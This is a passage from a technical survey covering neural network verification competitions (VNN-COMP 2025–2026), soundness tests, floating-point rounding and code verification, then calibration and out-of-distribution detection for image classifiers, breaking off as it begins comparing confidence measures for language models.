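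The regular track of the 2025 competition had 16 benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted to include, and the extended track had nine. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9 out of 1,600, NeuralSAT 1,430.2 and PyRAT 1,228.4. *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024) reported that the α,β-CROWN team, led by Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois, had already won four years running.

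α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of about 2,700 specifications in the regular track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. But 1,080 of the specifications came from a single benchmark with tiny networks, so the total is a poor guide to how verifiers perform on larger ones. The table below gives its results on eight benchmarks from the two tracks.

| Network | Weights | Inputs that may vary | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
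|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | 6 | The drone settles towards its target | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | Rewording does not change the label | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advice suits the situation | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Small pixel changes do not change the label | 125 | 0 | 75 |
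| CIFAR-100 photograph classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Same | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet photograph classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Same | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Generators of road images | 0.5–68 million | 5 | The car in the image is at the requested distance | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG16 photograph classifier | 138 million | 1 pixel to all 150,528 values | Pixel changes do not change the label | 17 | 1 | 0 |

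The number of weights alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every specification for VGG16, the largest network in the competition, but left more than a third unsettled for the CIFAR-100 classifiers, which are less than a thirtieth of its size. Some of the VGG16 specifications allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most ReLUs fixed on or off, so the verifier has few ReLUs to split into cases. The image generators have up to 68 million weights but only five inputs, few enough for a verifier to split the input ranges.

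The properties that verifiers check can also be modest. MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, requires a classifier to keep its label when the camera moves by, for example, 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera moves much further than that in normal use. α,β-CROWN proved 94 of the benchmark's 100 specifications and found counterexamples to five.

The safeNLP benchmark shows another gap between a specification and its purpose. Its networks are small classifiers that sort sentences, for instance by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. For each sentence, the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains the lists for many rewordings with the same meaning, and the classifier must give every point in the box the same label. The box also contains points that no sentence produces, so a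 counterexample may not correspond to anything a user could type. A proof covers the classifier but not the language model, which might place a new rewording outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

The table also cannot show how often networks are robust, because the benchmarks' designers selected the specifications. For the vision transformer benchmark, they removed images on which an attack succeeded or simple linear bounds proved the property. The α,β-CROWN team designed that benchmark and several others, though competing teams voted on which benchmarks would count in the regular track.

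*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, found that leading verifiers complement one another. In one category of the 2022 competition, two tools with similar overall results each settled many specifications that the other did not. An engineer could therefore prove more by running several verifiers, but would then rely on all of them being sound.

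### Results in 2026

The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones. α,β-CROWN won for the sixth year in a row with 2,344.0 points out of 2,400. Vibecheck, the verifier written with Claude Code, came second with 2,278.6, well ahead of PyRAT, which scored 1,813.6. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 regular-track specifications, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck settled 3,108.

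On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 specifications, up from 129 the year before. The designers choose the images at random, so part of the difference may be luck.

SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. These results indicate that a basic search will usually find a counterexample if a network fails a specification, but proving that a network meets one usually takes the more elaborate methods described earlier.

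The winning score partly reflects how easy some benchmarks have become. Kaulen built a harder benchmark from the six classifiers with certified training described earlier, choosing ten specifications for each network. α,β-CROWN had failed to settle three of each network's ten within 1,000 seconds. In the competition, with an average limit of six minutes, it settled 38 of the 60 specifications, while Vibecheck settled 33 and PyRAT 16.

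A new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, also let designers specify properties that involve more than one run of a network, whereas local robustness concerns one run at a time. For example, the designers of a video player that uses a network to choose picture quality might want to prove that a faster connection never leads to a lower quality. The verifier then has to consider two inputs at once and show that their outputs are in the right order. Earlier entrants could express this only by building a larger network containing two copies of the original. In 2026 the extended track included 50 specifications of this kind for ACAS Xu.

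### Transformers and compact proofs

Current language models are transformers, which are especially hard to verify. A transformer's "attention" layers set how much each part of the input influences every other part, by multiplying numbers that all depend on the input and by taking exponentials. Interval calculation gives loose bounds on such products. If a number lies between −1 and 1, its square lies between 0 and 1, but an interval calculation that treats the two factors as unrelated gives −1 to 1. Splitting ReLUs into "on" and "off" doesn't help with this, so the verifier has to split the ranges of other quantities as well.

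The two vision transformers in the competition are very small by modern standards, with two or three layers, three attention heads and about 70,000 weights. Their designers replaced one standard component with another that is easier to bound. The models label about 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The specifications allow each pixel value to change by 1 step in 255. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 specifications, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67. Nobody found a counterexample, so the other 75 remain undecided.

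In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues proved a lower limit on accuracy over all possible inputs, rather than local robustness. They studied one-layer transformers trained on simple tasks, such as reading four numbers from 0 to 63 and naming the largest. That task has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can find the exact accuracy by trying them all, but this quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer.

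Understanding how the network works makes a shorter proof possible. The trained transformers mostly attend to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof can therefore separately bound how much attention the smaller numbers can attract and how much they can disturb the copying. This requires calculations on small groups of numbers instead of whole sequences. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of such proofs and tested them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed lower accuracy, and those based on a more faithful account of the network guaranteed higher accuracy.

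The main obstacle was noise in the weights. A trained network contains many small deviations from its simple rule, and they have no pattern that a compact proof could use. The proof therefore has to assume the worst case for all of them at once, and in a deeper network these worst cases would accumulate from layer to layer. Even if researchers understood a large model's main mechanisms well, compact proofs might not guarantee anything useful about it.

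Current language models are far larger than the competition's vision transformers. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, more than ten million times as many. Language models also have far more possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten pieces. In September 2026 the NeuralSAT team proposed ZonoGPT, a method for bounding the values inside large GPT-style models. But even with tighter bounds, a verifier would still need a specification to check, and "gives a truthful answer" is at least as hard to define precisely as "picture of a stop sign".

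### Tests with known answers

The organisers can detect a false "proved" verdict only if somebody has a counterexample. If no tool finds one, the false verdict earns 10 points. The organisers therefore include benchmarks whose answers they know in advance.

One of these, SAT ReLU, turns logic puzzles into networks, much like the NP-completeness proof described earlier. Each network can produce a certain output only if its puzzle has a solution. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) explain in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* how to generate such puzzles with known answers. For a solvable puzzle, they choose a solution first and then add only clauses that it satisfies. For an unsolvable one, they start with a contradiction, "A" and "not A", and disguise it by repeatedly replacing a clause with two longer versions, one adding "or B" and the other adding "or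 not B". The puzzle stays unsolvable because B is either true or false, so any solution that satisfied both new clauses would also satisfy the old one.

In 2025, three verifiers gave the right verdict on all 100 SAT ReLU networks. SobolBox, which relies on sampling and is openly unsound, was right on 10 and wrong on 33.

SoundnessBench tests more directly for false proofs. Its designers trained a network to have counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. In 2025 all 50 specifications were false, so any "proved" verdict had to be a mistake. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its team had designed the benchmark. NeuralSAT found 30 but declared 12 other specifications proved, and CORA found none and declared 18 proved. Both tools are supposed to be sound, so the errors probably come from bugs or numerical problems in the programs.

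### Counting the errors

The organisers of the 2025 competition published two counts of incorrect results because some counterexamples failed when they reran them. These inputs had broken a property on one machine, but on the organisers' machine rounding made the outputs slightly different and the property held. Under the exact rule, the organisers accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property on their machine, while under the tolerant rule they also accepted one that missed by up to one millionth.

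| Verifier | Settled in 2025, exact rule | Incorrect in 2025, exact rule | Incorrect in 2025, tolerant rule | Incorrect in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 | 0 |

These figures cover the regular track and include cases where a verifier reported a counterexample but failed to supply it in a valid form. Such mistakes are less dangerous than false proofs, because a user can catch them by running the network. Agate, a newcomer, had 955 incorrect results in 2026. Its developer attributes its poor showing partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

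The tolerant rule raises the counts because it accepts more counterexamples, each of which can contradict another tool's proof. For NeuralSAT and CORA, the whole increase comes from the 12 and 18 false proofs, respectively, on SoundnessBench. The exact rule had scored these as correct, even though the benchmark's designers knew they were wrong. Kaulen and colleagues suggest using known answers directly in future.

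NNV's increase comes entirely from the CIFAR-100 classifiers. Under the exact rule, NNV received credit for 190 proofs there, while α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 counterexamples. That makes 219 verdicts on 200 specifications, so at least 19 specifications were both "proved" and "disproved", and both tools received full points for them. NNV's sampling method for large networks may explain some of the conflicting proofs.

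SobolBox, which relies on sampling, declared 816 specifications proved on safeNLP, and 403 of these were incorrect under the tolerant rule. The safeNLP networks have 30 inputs, too many for sample points to cover the input space densely. On a benchmark whose networks have only two inputs, where dense coverage is possible, SobolBox settled all 32 specifications correctly.

Excluding SobolBox, under 3% of each tool's verdicts were incorrect in 2025 under either rule. These rates are probably too low, because a false proof goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. This matters most for α,β-CROWN, the strongest verifier. In 2025, it was the only tool with results on the drone controller, so no other tool could have exposed an error in its 68 proofs. Its single incorrect result in 2026 is reassuring, but doesn't establish its error rate on the hardest problems.

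Some developers have begun to check the verifier's intermediate calculations for errors. ACT, an entrant from the University of New South Wales, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that its internal values stay within the bounds the verifier has calculated. A single value outside those bounds means there is a bug, even if the final verdict is right. The check can miss bugs that the samples don't trigger, and ACT had ten incorrect results in 2026.

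For 2026 the organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. They had allowed a tolerance on the inputs, which was a mistake in principle because it enlarges the box. A property can hold everywhere inside the original box but fail just outside it, so a proof and a "counterexample" could both seem right. The input must now lie exactly inside the box. If the network's output on a fixed reference system then breaks the property with no tolerance applied, the counterexample is valid and overrides contrary proofs. If the output falls short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but tools that claimed a proof lose none. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline cases reproducible but doesn't settle them, because the reference system also rounds its numbers.

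### Rounding and the deployed network

The replay problem comes from the difference between a network as a mathematical function and the program that runs it. Rounding can make the program's result depend on the order of its steps. In 64-bit floating point, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, while computing 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

The order matters because a network adds up long lists of products, and computers add them in different orders. A graphics processor splits a sum among many small processors and combines their results. The order can change with the hardware, the software library and even the number of images processed together, and on some systems it varies from one run to the next.

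Many verifiers already allow for their own rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the value exact arithmetic would give always lies between them. But Szász and colleagues point out that the deployed network may compute a different value. In the example, a verifier that subtracts first gets the interval from 1 to 1, which contains the exact answer, but a machine that adds first returns 0. Szász and colleagues proved that this can happen with any fixed way of rounding, and that running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not prevent it.

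All eight verifiers tested, including β-CROWN, erred in at least some cases on the altered networks described earlier. Some of these networks classified about 98% of handwritten digits correctly in one ordinary software setup and almost none in another.

The danger is much smaller for a network that nobody has tampered with. Rounding usually changes the scores only slightly, so it matters mainly when two labels are almost tied. An engineer can guard against this by using the verifier to prove that the right label wins by more than the expected rounding error. This doesn't protect a buyer who gets both the network and the proof from an untrusted supplier, because the supplier could have altered the network to exploit rounding on the buyer's machine.

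Szász and colleagues describe what a solution would need, though they don't offer a finished one. If the deployed system always adds in the same known order, a verifier that follows that order and the same rounding rules can give bounds that hold for the real outputs. The developer would have to give up some of the speed of flexible parallel computation. If the order can vary, the verifier would have to allow for the worst order, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard to find. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers as whole multiples of a small unit and makes rounding errors easier to bound.

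### Verifying the network's code

Engineers could also verify the program that implements the network. Software verifiers analyse code in languages such as C and follow the computer's rounding rules exactly, so a correct proof would apply to the network as it actually runs.

Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small C programs with known answers. Some of the programs compute a single function, and others contain whole networks with up to 170,000 weights. One program computes SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

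SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

In exact arithmetic, SoftSign(x) never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but a number about three millionths larger than 15 gives roughly 0.93749994. A proof that the mathematical function never decreases would therefore not hold for the program.

For functions of one number, the researchers found the right answers by trying all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible 32-bit inputs. Functions of two numbers have about 18 billion billion possible input combinations, too many to try, so for larger programs the researchers built networks whose behaviour they could work out in advance.

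On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, an incorrect one on 3%, and no verdict on the rest. Roughly one in five of their definite verdicts was wrong, a far worse record than that of the leading tools in VNN-COMP. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the two kinds of tool faced different problems, and exact rounding makes a problem much harder. But none of the software verifiers could reliably handle more than one layer of a network at a time, so engineers can't yet close the deployment gap for whole networks just by switching to one.

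Functions such as exponentials cause part of the difficulty. The C language doesn't fix the last digits of their results, so two standard libraries can return slightly different values, and a verifier has to assume which library the program will use. Correctly rounded libraries such as CORE-MATH, whose algorithms researchers have formally verified, remove this ambiguity by always returning the representable number closest to the exact answer. But when Manino and colleagues gave the verifiers explicit code for these functions, the results barely improved, and the size of the calculation remained a problem.

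Public tests seem to have helped more. After the researchers released an earlier version of their benchmark, most of the verifiers improved greatly on it between 2023 and 2024. The main software verification competition has included the new version since its 2026 edition, but improvement on it has so far been more moderate.

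## Experiments on classifiers given unfamiliar inputs

When a car's camera takes a photograph that the verifier's specification doesn't cover, such as one taken in fog, the classifier's confidence is almost the only evidence available of whether its output is right. That confidence is useful only if it falls when the classifier is likely to be wrong. Researchers have tested whether it does mainly on image classifiers, and some of the best-known early results no longer hold for newer networks.

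### Overconfidence on familiar images

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that confidence could be unreliable even on familiar images. They compared LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.049. The deeper network was more accurate, but its ECE was 0.165 because its confidence was far too high.

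Temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's scores by one number, cut the 110-layer network's ECE to 0.013 and a 152-layer ImageNet network's ECE from 0.055 to 0.019. More elaborate corrections did no better on images. One with about 10,000 adjustable numbers overfitted the 5,000 images used to tune it and raised the 110-layer network's ECE to 0.255.

Guo and colleagues suggested a cause, though they didn't claim to have proved it. A large network eventually labels almost every training image correctly. It can then reduce its logarithmic penalty on those images by raising its confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified on new images. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the logarithmic penalty on them rose.

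These results suggested that calibration would get worse as networks became larger and more accurate. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested 180 models from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) and found no such general trend. Two newer designs, the vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. Neither relies on convolutions, the small filters that older networks slide across an image. The amount of training data mattered much less. After temperature scaling, one convolutional network had an ECE of 0.0185 whether it had first trained on 1.3 million images or 300 million.

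Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that three newer network designs were underconfident on ImageNet, whereas earlier networks had been overconfident. One of the three, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for a vision transformer. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration errors to 0.016 and 0.021. Developers can therefore usually correct miscalibration in either direction on familiar images, but they have to measure it for each network.

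### Why confidence can rise far from the data

Suppose a network distinguishes cats from dogs by weight alone, and all its training animals weighed between 2 and 40 kilograms. For an animal weighing w kilograms, its two scores are

dog = ReLU(0.5w − 5) and cat = ReLU(5 − 0.5w).

The dog score minus the cat score is always 0.5w − 5. At 14 kilograms the difference is 2, which the softmax function turns into 88% confidence in "dog". At 20 kilograms the confidence is 99.3%. A 500-kilogram horse gives a difference of 245, so the network assigns "dog" a higher confidence for the horse than for any real dog.

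Temperature scaling doesn't solve this. At a temperature of 10, the difference for the horse is still 24.5, which gives a confidence above 99.999999%, while the confidence for the 14-kilogram dog falls to 55%.

The same thing happens in larger ReLU networks. With one input variable, each label's score follows a line with a limited number of bends. Beyond the last bend, the gap between the leading scores grows without limit unless their lines are parallel. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for any number of input variables. Multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence in some label arbitrarily close to 100%. The proof assumes that no two labels' scores change in exactly the same way in the outer regions, which is almost always true of a trained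 network.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues still trained image classifiers to give low confidence on random noise. This training reduced the classifiers' confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar.

Another remedy is to change the network's design. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class whose score exceeds all the others when an input is far enough from the training data. In the example, this could be a "neither" score that grows with the square of the animal's weight. The network would then label the horse "neither". But the guarantee covers only distant inputs, so it doesn't help with a 20-kilogram goat, which weighs the same as many dogs.

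### Four signals of unfamiliarity

Besides checking a single network's confidence, developers can look for signs of unfamiliarity with an ensemble, a group of networks, often five or ten, that train separately from different random starting weights. The system averages their probabilities. Suppose that, for a foggy photograph, three of five networks give 90% to "stop sign" and 10% to "no entry", while the other two give the reverse. The average for "stop sign" is 58%, although every network was 90% confident in its own answer.

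Dropout produces similar variation from a single set of weights. During training, the program switches off a random selection of neurons at each step. All the neurons are normally on when the network is in use, but a developer can keep the random switching, run the same image many times and average the results.

Distance methods use the network's features, the list of numbers that its last hidden layer computes for each image. The developer records the average features of each class and measures how far a new image lies from the nearest average. The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how much familiar images vary in each direction. If they typically vary by 10 units in one direction and 1 unit in another, a distance of 5 units from the average is ordinary in the first direction and suspicious in the second.

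An out-of-distribution (OOD) score reduces evidence of this kind to one number, and the system rejects any image whose score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the softmax confidence. Others use the raw scores before softmax, a distance, or a combination of these.

Each signal can fail. Five networks trained on the same cats and dogs would probably all classify the horse as a dog, so their agreement would be little evidence that they were right. A distance method would easily flag the horse but not the goat.

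### Corrupted images and real changes of setting

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the standard early test of these methods in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tuned the temperature on ordinary images. Then they tested the networks on 80 corrupted versions of each test set, made by applying 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each. The table shows the median ECE across these versions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of them reached or exceeded.

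| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout in use | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

With temperature scaling, all five of Guo and colleagues' networks had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) below 1 percentage point on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. On the worst quarter of the corrupted sets, the same correction left an average gap of 18 percentage points or more. Ensembles did best under strong corruption. Their larger total size doesn't seem to be the reason, because widening a single network gave no such benefit. An ensemble of five networks was enough for most of the improvement.

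Ensembles weren't better in every test. When Ovadia and colleagues scrambled some of the input to a model that predicts ad clicks, the ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, about the same as a single network's 0.097, and temperature scaling raised it to 0.113. They also tested classifiers on DNA from a mixture of ten familiar kinds of bacteria and 60 unfamiliar ones. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given at least 90% confidence were right.

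Later networks stay better calibrated on corrupted images, though partly by accident. Minderer and colleagues found that the calibration of vision transformers and MLP-Mixers declined more slowly than that of older designs. Hekler and colleagues found that the ECE of their newest networks fell as corruption increased. These networks are underconfident on clear images, and corruption lowers their accuracy faster than their confidence, which narrows the gap between the two. For example, a network might state 75% confidence and be right 85% of the time on clear images, then state 68% and be right 70% of the time on blurred ones.

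Correcting the first error can therefore expose the second. Temperature scaling worsened the ECE of EVA, one of the newer networks, by 0.018 and 0.034 on the two strongest levels of corruption. The favourable pattern also disappeared when Hekler and colleagues retrained networks on photographs of skin lesions, and calibration got worse as corruption increased, even for the newer designs. They think the earlier robustness came from training on vast numbers of similar images, which medical collections can't provide.

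Results from artificially blurred images may also not apply to real changes. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a new scanner or wildlife cameras in new places. Networks first trained on very large general collections were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Averaging the predictions of three networks improved calibration further, especially when the developers calibrated each network first.

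Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the images used for calibration. In single networks, this improved calibration after a shift but often made it worse on familiar images. It also tended to harm ensembles. A developer may therefore have to choose which conditions to calibrate for.

Underconfidence and overconfidence can occur in the same system. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), ordinary classifiers typically become somewhat overconfident when the inputs shift, while the raw scores of models such as CLIP, which match images to text, give nearly equal probabilities to every label. The paper's method sets the image-text model's temperature by comparing its predictions with the ordinary classifier's, and needs no labels for the new images.

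Better calibration is not always worth a loss of accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared a large and a small version of the same convolutional network. The large version's error rate was 8 percentage points lower, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.009 higher. When a model could decline to classify an image for a fixed penalty, the more accurate version had the lower total penalty, provided it declined no more than about 70% of images.

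### Noisy data and lack of knowledge

Ambiguous inputs and novel ones produce different kinds of uncertainty. A half-hidden sign causes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data and wouldn't be reduced by more training photographs. A foreign sign causes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and would be reduced by training on foreign signs. According to *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025), aleatoric uncertainty should be high where training examples are plentiful but their labels conflict, and epistemic uncertainty should be high where examples are scarce.

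*Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) describes the usual way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble of networks. The calculation uses entropy, which is 0 bits when one label has all the probability and 1 bit when two labels have half each. The entropy of the networks' averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of their individual predictions is the aleatoric part, and the total minus the aleatoric part is the epistemic part.

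If two networks both give 50% to "stop sign" and 50% to "no entry", the total uncertainty and the networks' average entropy are both 1 bit, so none of the uncertainty is epistemic. If one network is certain of "stop sign" and the other of "no entry", the total is still 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is 0, so all the uncertainty is epistemic.

Researchers dispute whether this calculation separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a paper about uncertainty in language-model agents, cites experiments in which the aleatoric estimate detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic one. The epistemic estimate also predicted disagreement among human labellers as well as the aleatoric one.

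One reason is that networks can share a mistake. Suppose every network in an ensemble is too simple to distinguish two signs and answers 50–50. The calculation counts this as noise in the data, although a better network could tell the signs apart. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in another paper titled *Position*, argue that this kind of bias makes current methods overstate aleatoric uncertainty and understate epistemic uncertainty. Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, support this with tests in which they knew the true uncertainty. Most methods missed the bias, though two based on a statistical technique called Gaussian processes came closest to the true values.

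Larger networks may make the problem worse. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that estimates of epistemic uncertainty can vanish as networks grow, leaving total uncertainty almost identical to the aleatoric part.

*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its method gives each kind of uncertainty its own weights and training target. One set of weights learns to predict the model's errors (epistemic uncertainty), and the other learns how ambiguous each example is (aleatoric uncertainty). On five benchmarks the two estimates were much less correlated than usual, and the aleatoric estimate tracked the recorded ambiguity. This is good evidence that the two can be separated when a dataset records how ambiguous its examples are, but most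 image collections have only one label per picture and so lack that information.

The dispute matters more to a developer deciding whether to collect more training data or buy a better camera than it does for abstention, since a car should slow down whether a sign is half-hidden or foreign.

### Detecting unknown classes

The hardest unfamiliar inputs belong to none of the classes a network was trained on, because any label it gives them is wrong. Researchers usually evaluate out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, which try to flag unfamiliar inputs, in two ways. One is to set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then measure the percentage of unfamiliar images it also accepts. The other is to calculate the AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. A detector that guessed at random would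 accept 95% of unfamiliar images on the first measure and score 0.5 on the second.

Results depend heavily on how closely the unknown classes resemble the known ones. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests detectors on Swin, a transformer trained on ImageNet. Plain softmax confidence accepted as familiar 37% of the images in iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, and 81% of those in SSB-Hard, whose classes are much closer to ImageNet's. The paper's own detector reduced these figures to 15% and 70%. ASH, another published detector, was almost useless on this network, accepting more than 93% of the images in every set.

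Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores can't fully solve the problem. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training hadn't required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so the features it computed for the two overlapped. Softmax confidence has a further weakness, since it may be low for a familiar but half-hidden sign and high for an unknown one.

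A recent benchmark shows how much current detectors still miss. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built it from 2,597 ImageNet photographs that an earlier relabelling project couldn't assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators checked each one and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside those classes. Over half were close relatives of a known class, such as a different breed of animal or a nearly identical musical instrument. For example, ImageNet had labelled a photograph of a fish called a Denison barb as an electric ray.

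Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detectors on each of eight networks trained for ImageNet. The best combination accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar photographs as familiar, and the lowest rate for ResNet-50, an older network, was 80.2%. No combination in the study got below 51%, even with models that match images to text. These photographs are unusually hard because people had already mistaken them for ImageNet classes. The miss rate would be lower for most unfamiliar images, but a system that has to detect an unknown species or a slightly different device can't rely on current detectors.

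Errors in a benchmark can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a test whose supposedly unknown class was in the training data. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, and it rose to 0.911 after the researchers removed the class from training.

Developers can make the opposite error when they train a detector on examples of unfamiliar images. They usually test it on other images from the same collection, and *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) shows that this can make it look much better than it is. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, a simple detector trained on the networks' features reached an average AUROC of 0.945 under the usual test. On a collection it had never seen, it reached 0.747, below the 0.808 of a score that needed no unfamiliar examples. The detector had mostly learned to recognise particular collections. On ImageNet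 the drop was smaller, from 0.989 to 0.917, and the trained detector still beat the untrained score, which reached 0.891. Choosing only one constant on a separate validation collection caused no such inflation on either benchmark.

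## Experiments on whether language models know when they are wrong

An image classifier gives every label on a fixed list a score, so its confidence is easy to measure. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it can word the same answer in many ways. Researchers therefore measure its confidence in several ways, which often give different results.

### Four ways to read confidence

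At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) calculate the model's confidence in an answer by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose and taking the nth root, where n is the number of tokens. If a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the product is 0.216 and the confidence is its cube root, 0.6. Taking the root keeps long answers from getting low scores just because more probabilities are multiplied together.

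Token probabilities depend on wording as well as on facts. A model might strongly favour Paris as the place where a treaty was signed but split its probability between "Paris" and "It was signed in Paris", which lowers the probability of each. On multiple-choice questions, researchers can avoid this problem by using the probability of the answer's letter.

A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Researchers can also let it answer in ordinary language and have a second model convert phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not sure" into a number. Both methods work with any chatbot, but the stated confidence may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

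Agreement methods ask the same question several times. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced the best-known version, semantic entropy, in 2023. It groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy of the groups. Suppose a model answers a question about a date ten times, and six answers mean 1912, three mean 1913 and one means 1921. The entropy is

−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.3 bits.

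If all ten answers agreed, it would be 0. A simpler measure, answer frequency, would give the answer 1912 a confidence of 60%. Neither measure can detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

The remaining method uses a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) and predicts whether the answer is right. Researchers usually train the probe on answers they have already marked right or wrong. Jannik Kossen and colleagues instead trained probes to predict semantic entropy, so a trained probe can estimate it without repeated answers to the same question.

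| Method | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's output probabilities, which some providers withhold | Almost none |
| Stated number | Text only | A few more words |
| Stated phrase | Text only | A second model to judge the wording |
| Agreement | Text only | Several more answers and a comparison of their meanings |
| Probe | Internal activations, and examples to train on | Very little after training |

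### Comparing the methods

Tao and colleagues compared the three methods that need only one answer. They tested 80 models, with between 0.6 billion and 671 billion weights, on MMLU-Pro, a difficult set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. On average, phrases did best, beating the next best method by about 10% in both expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one.

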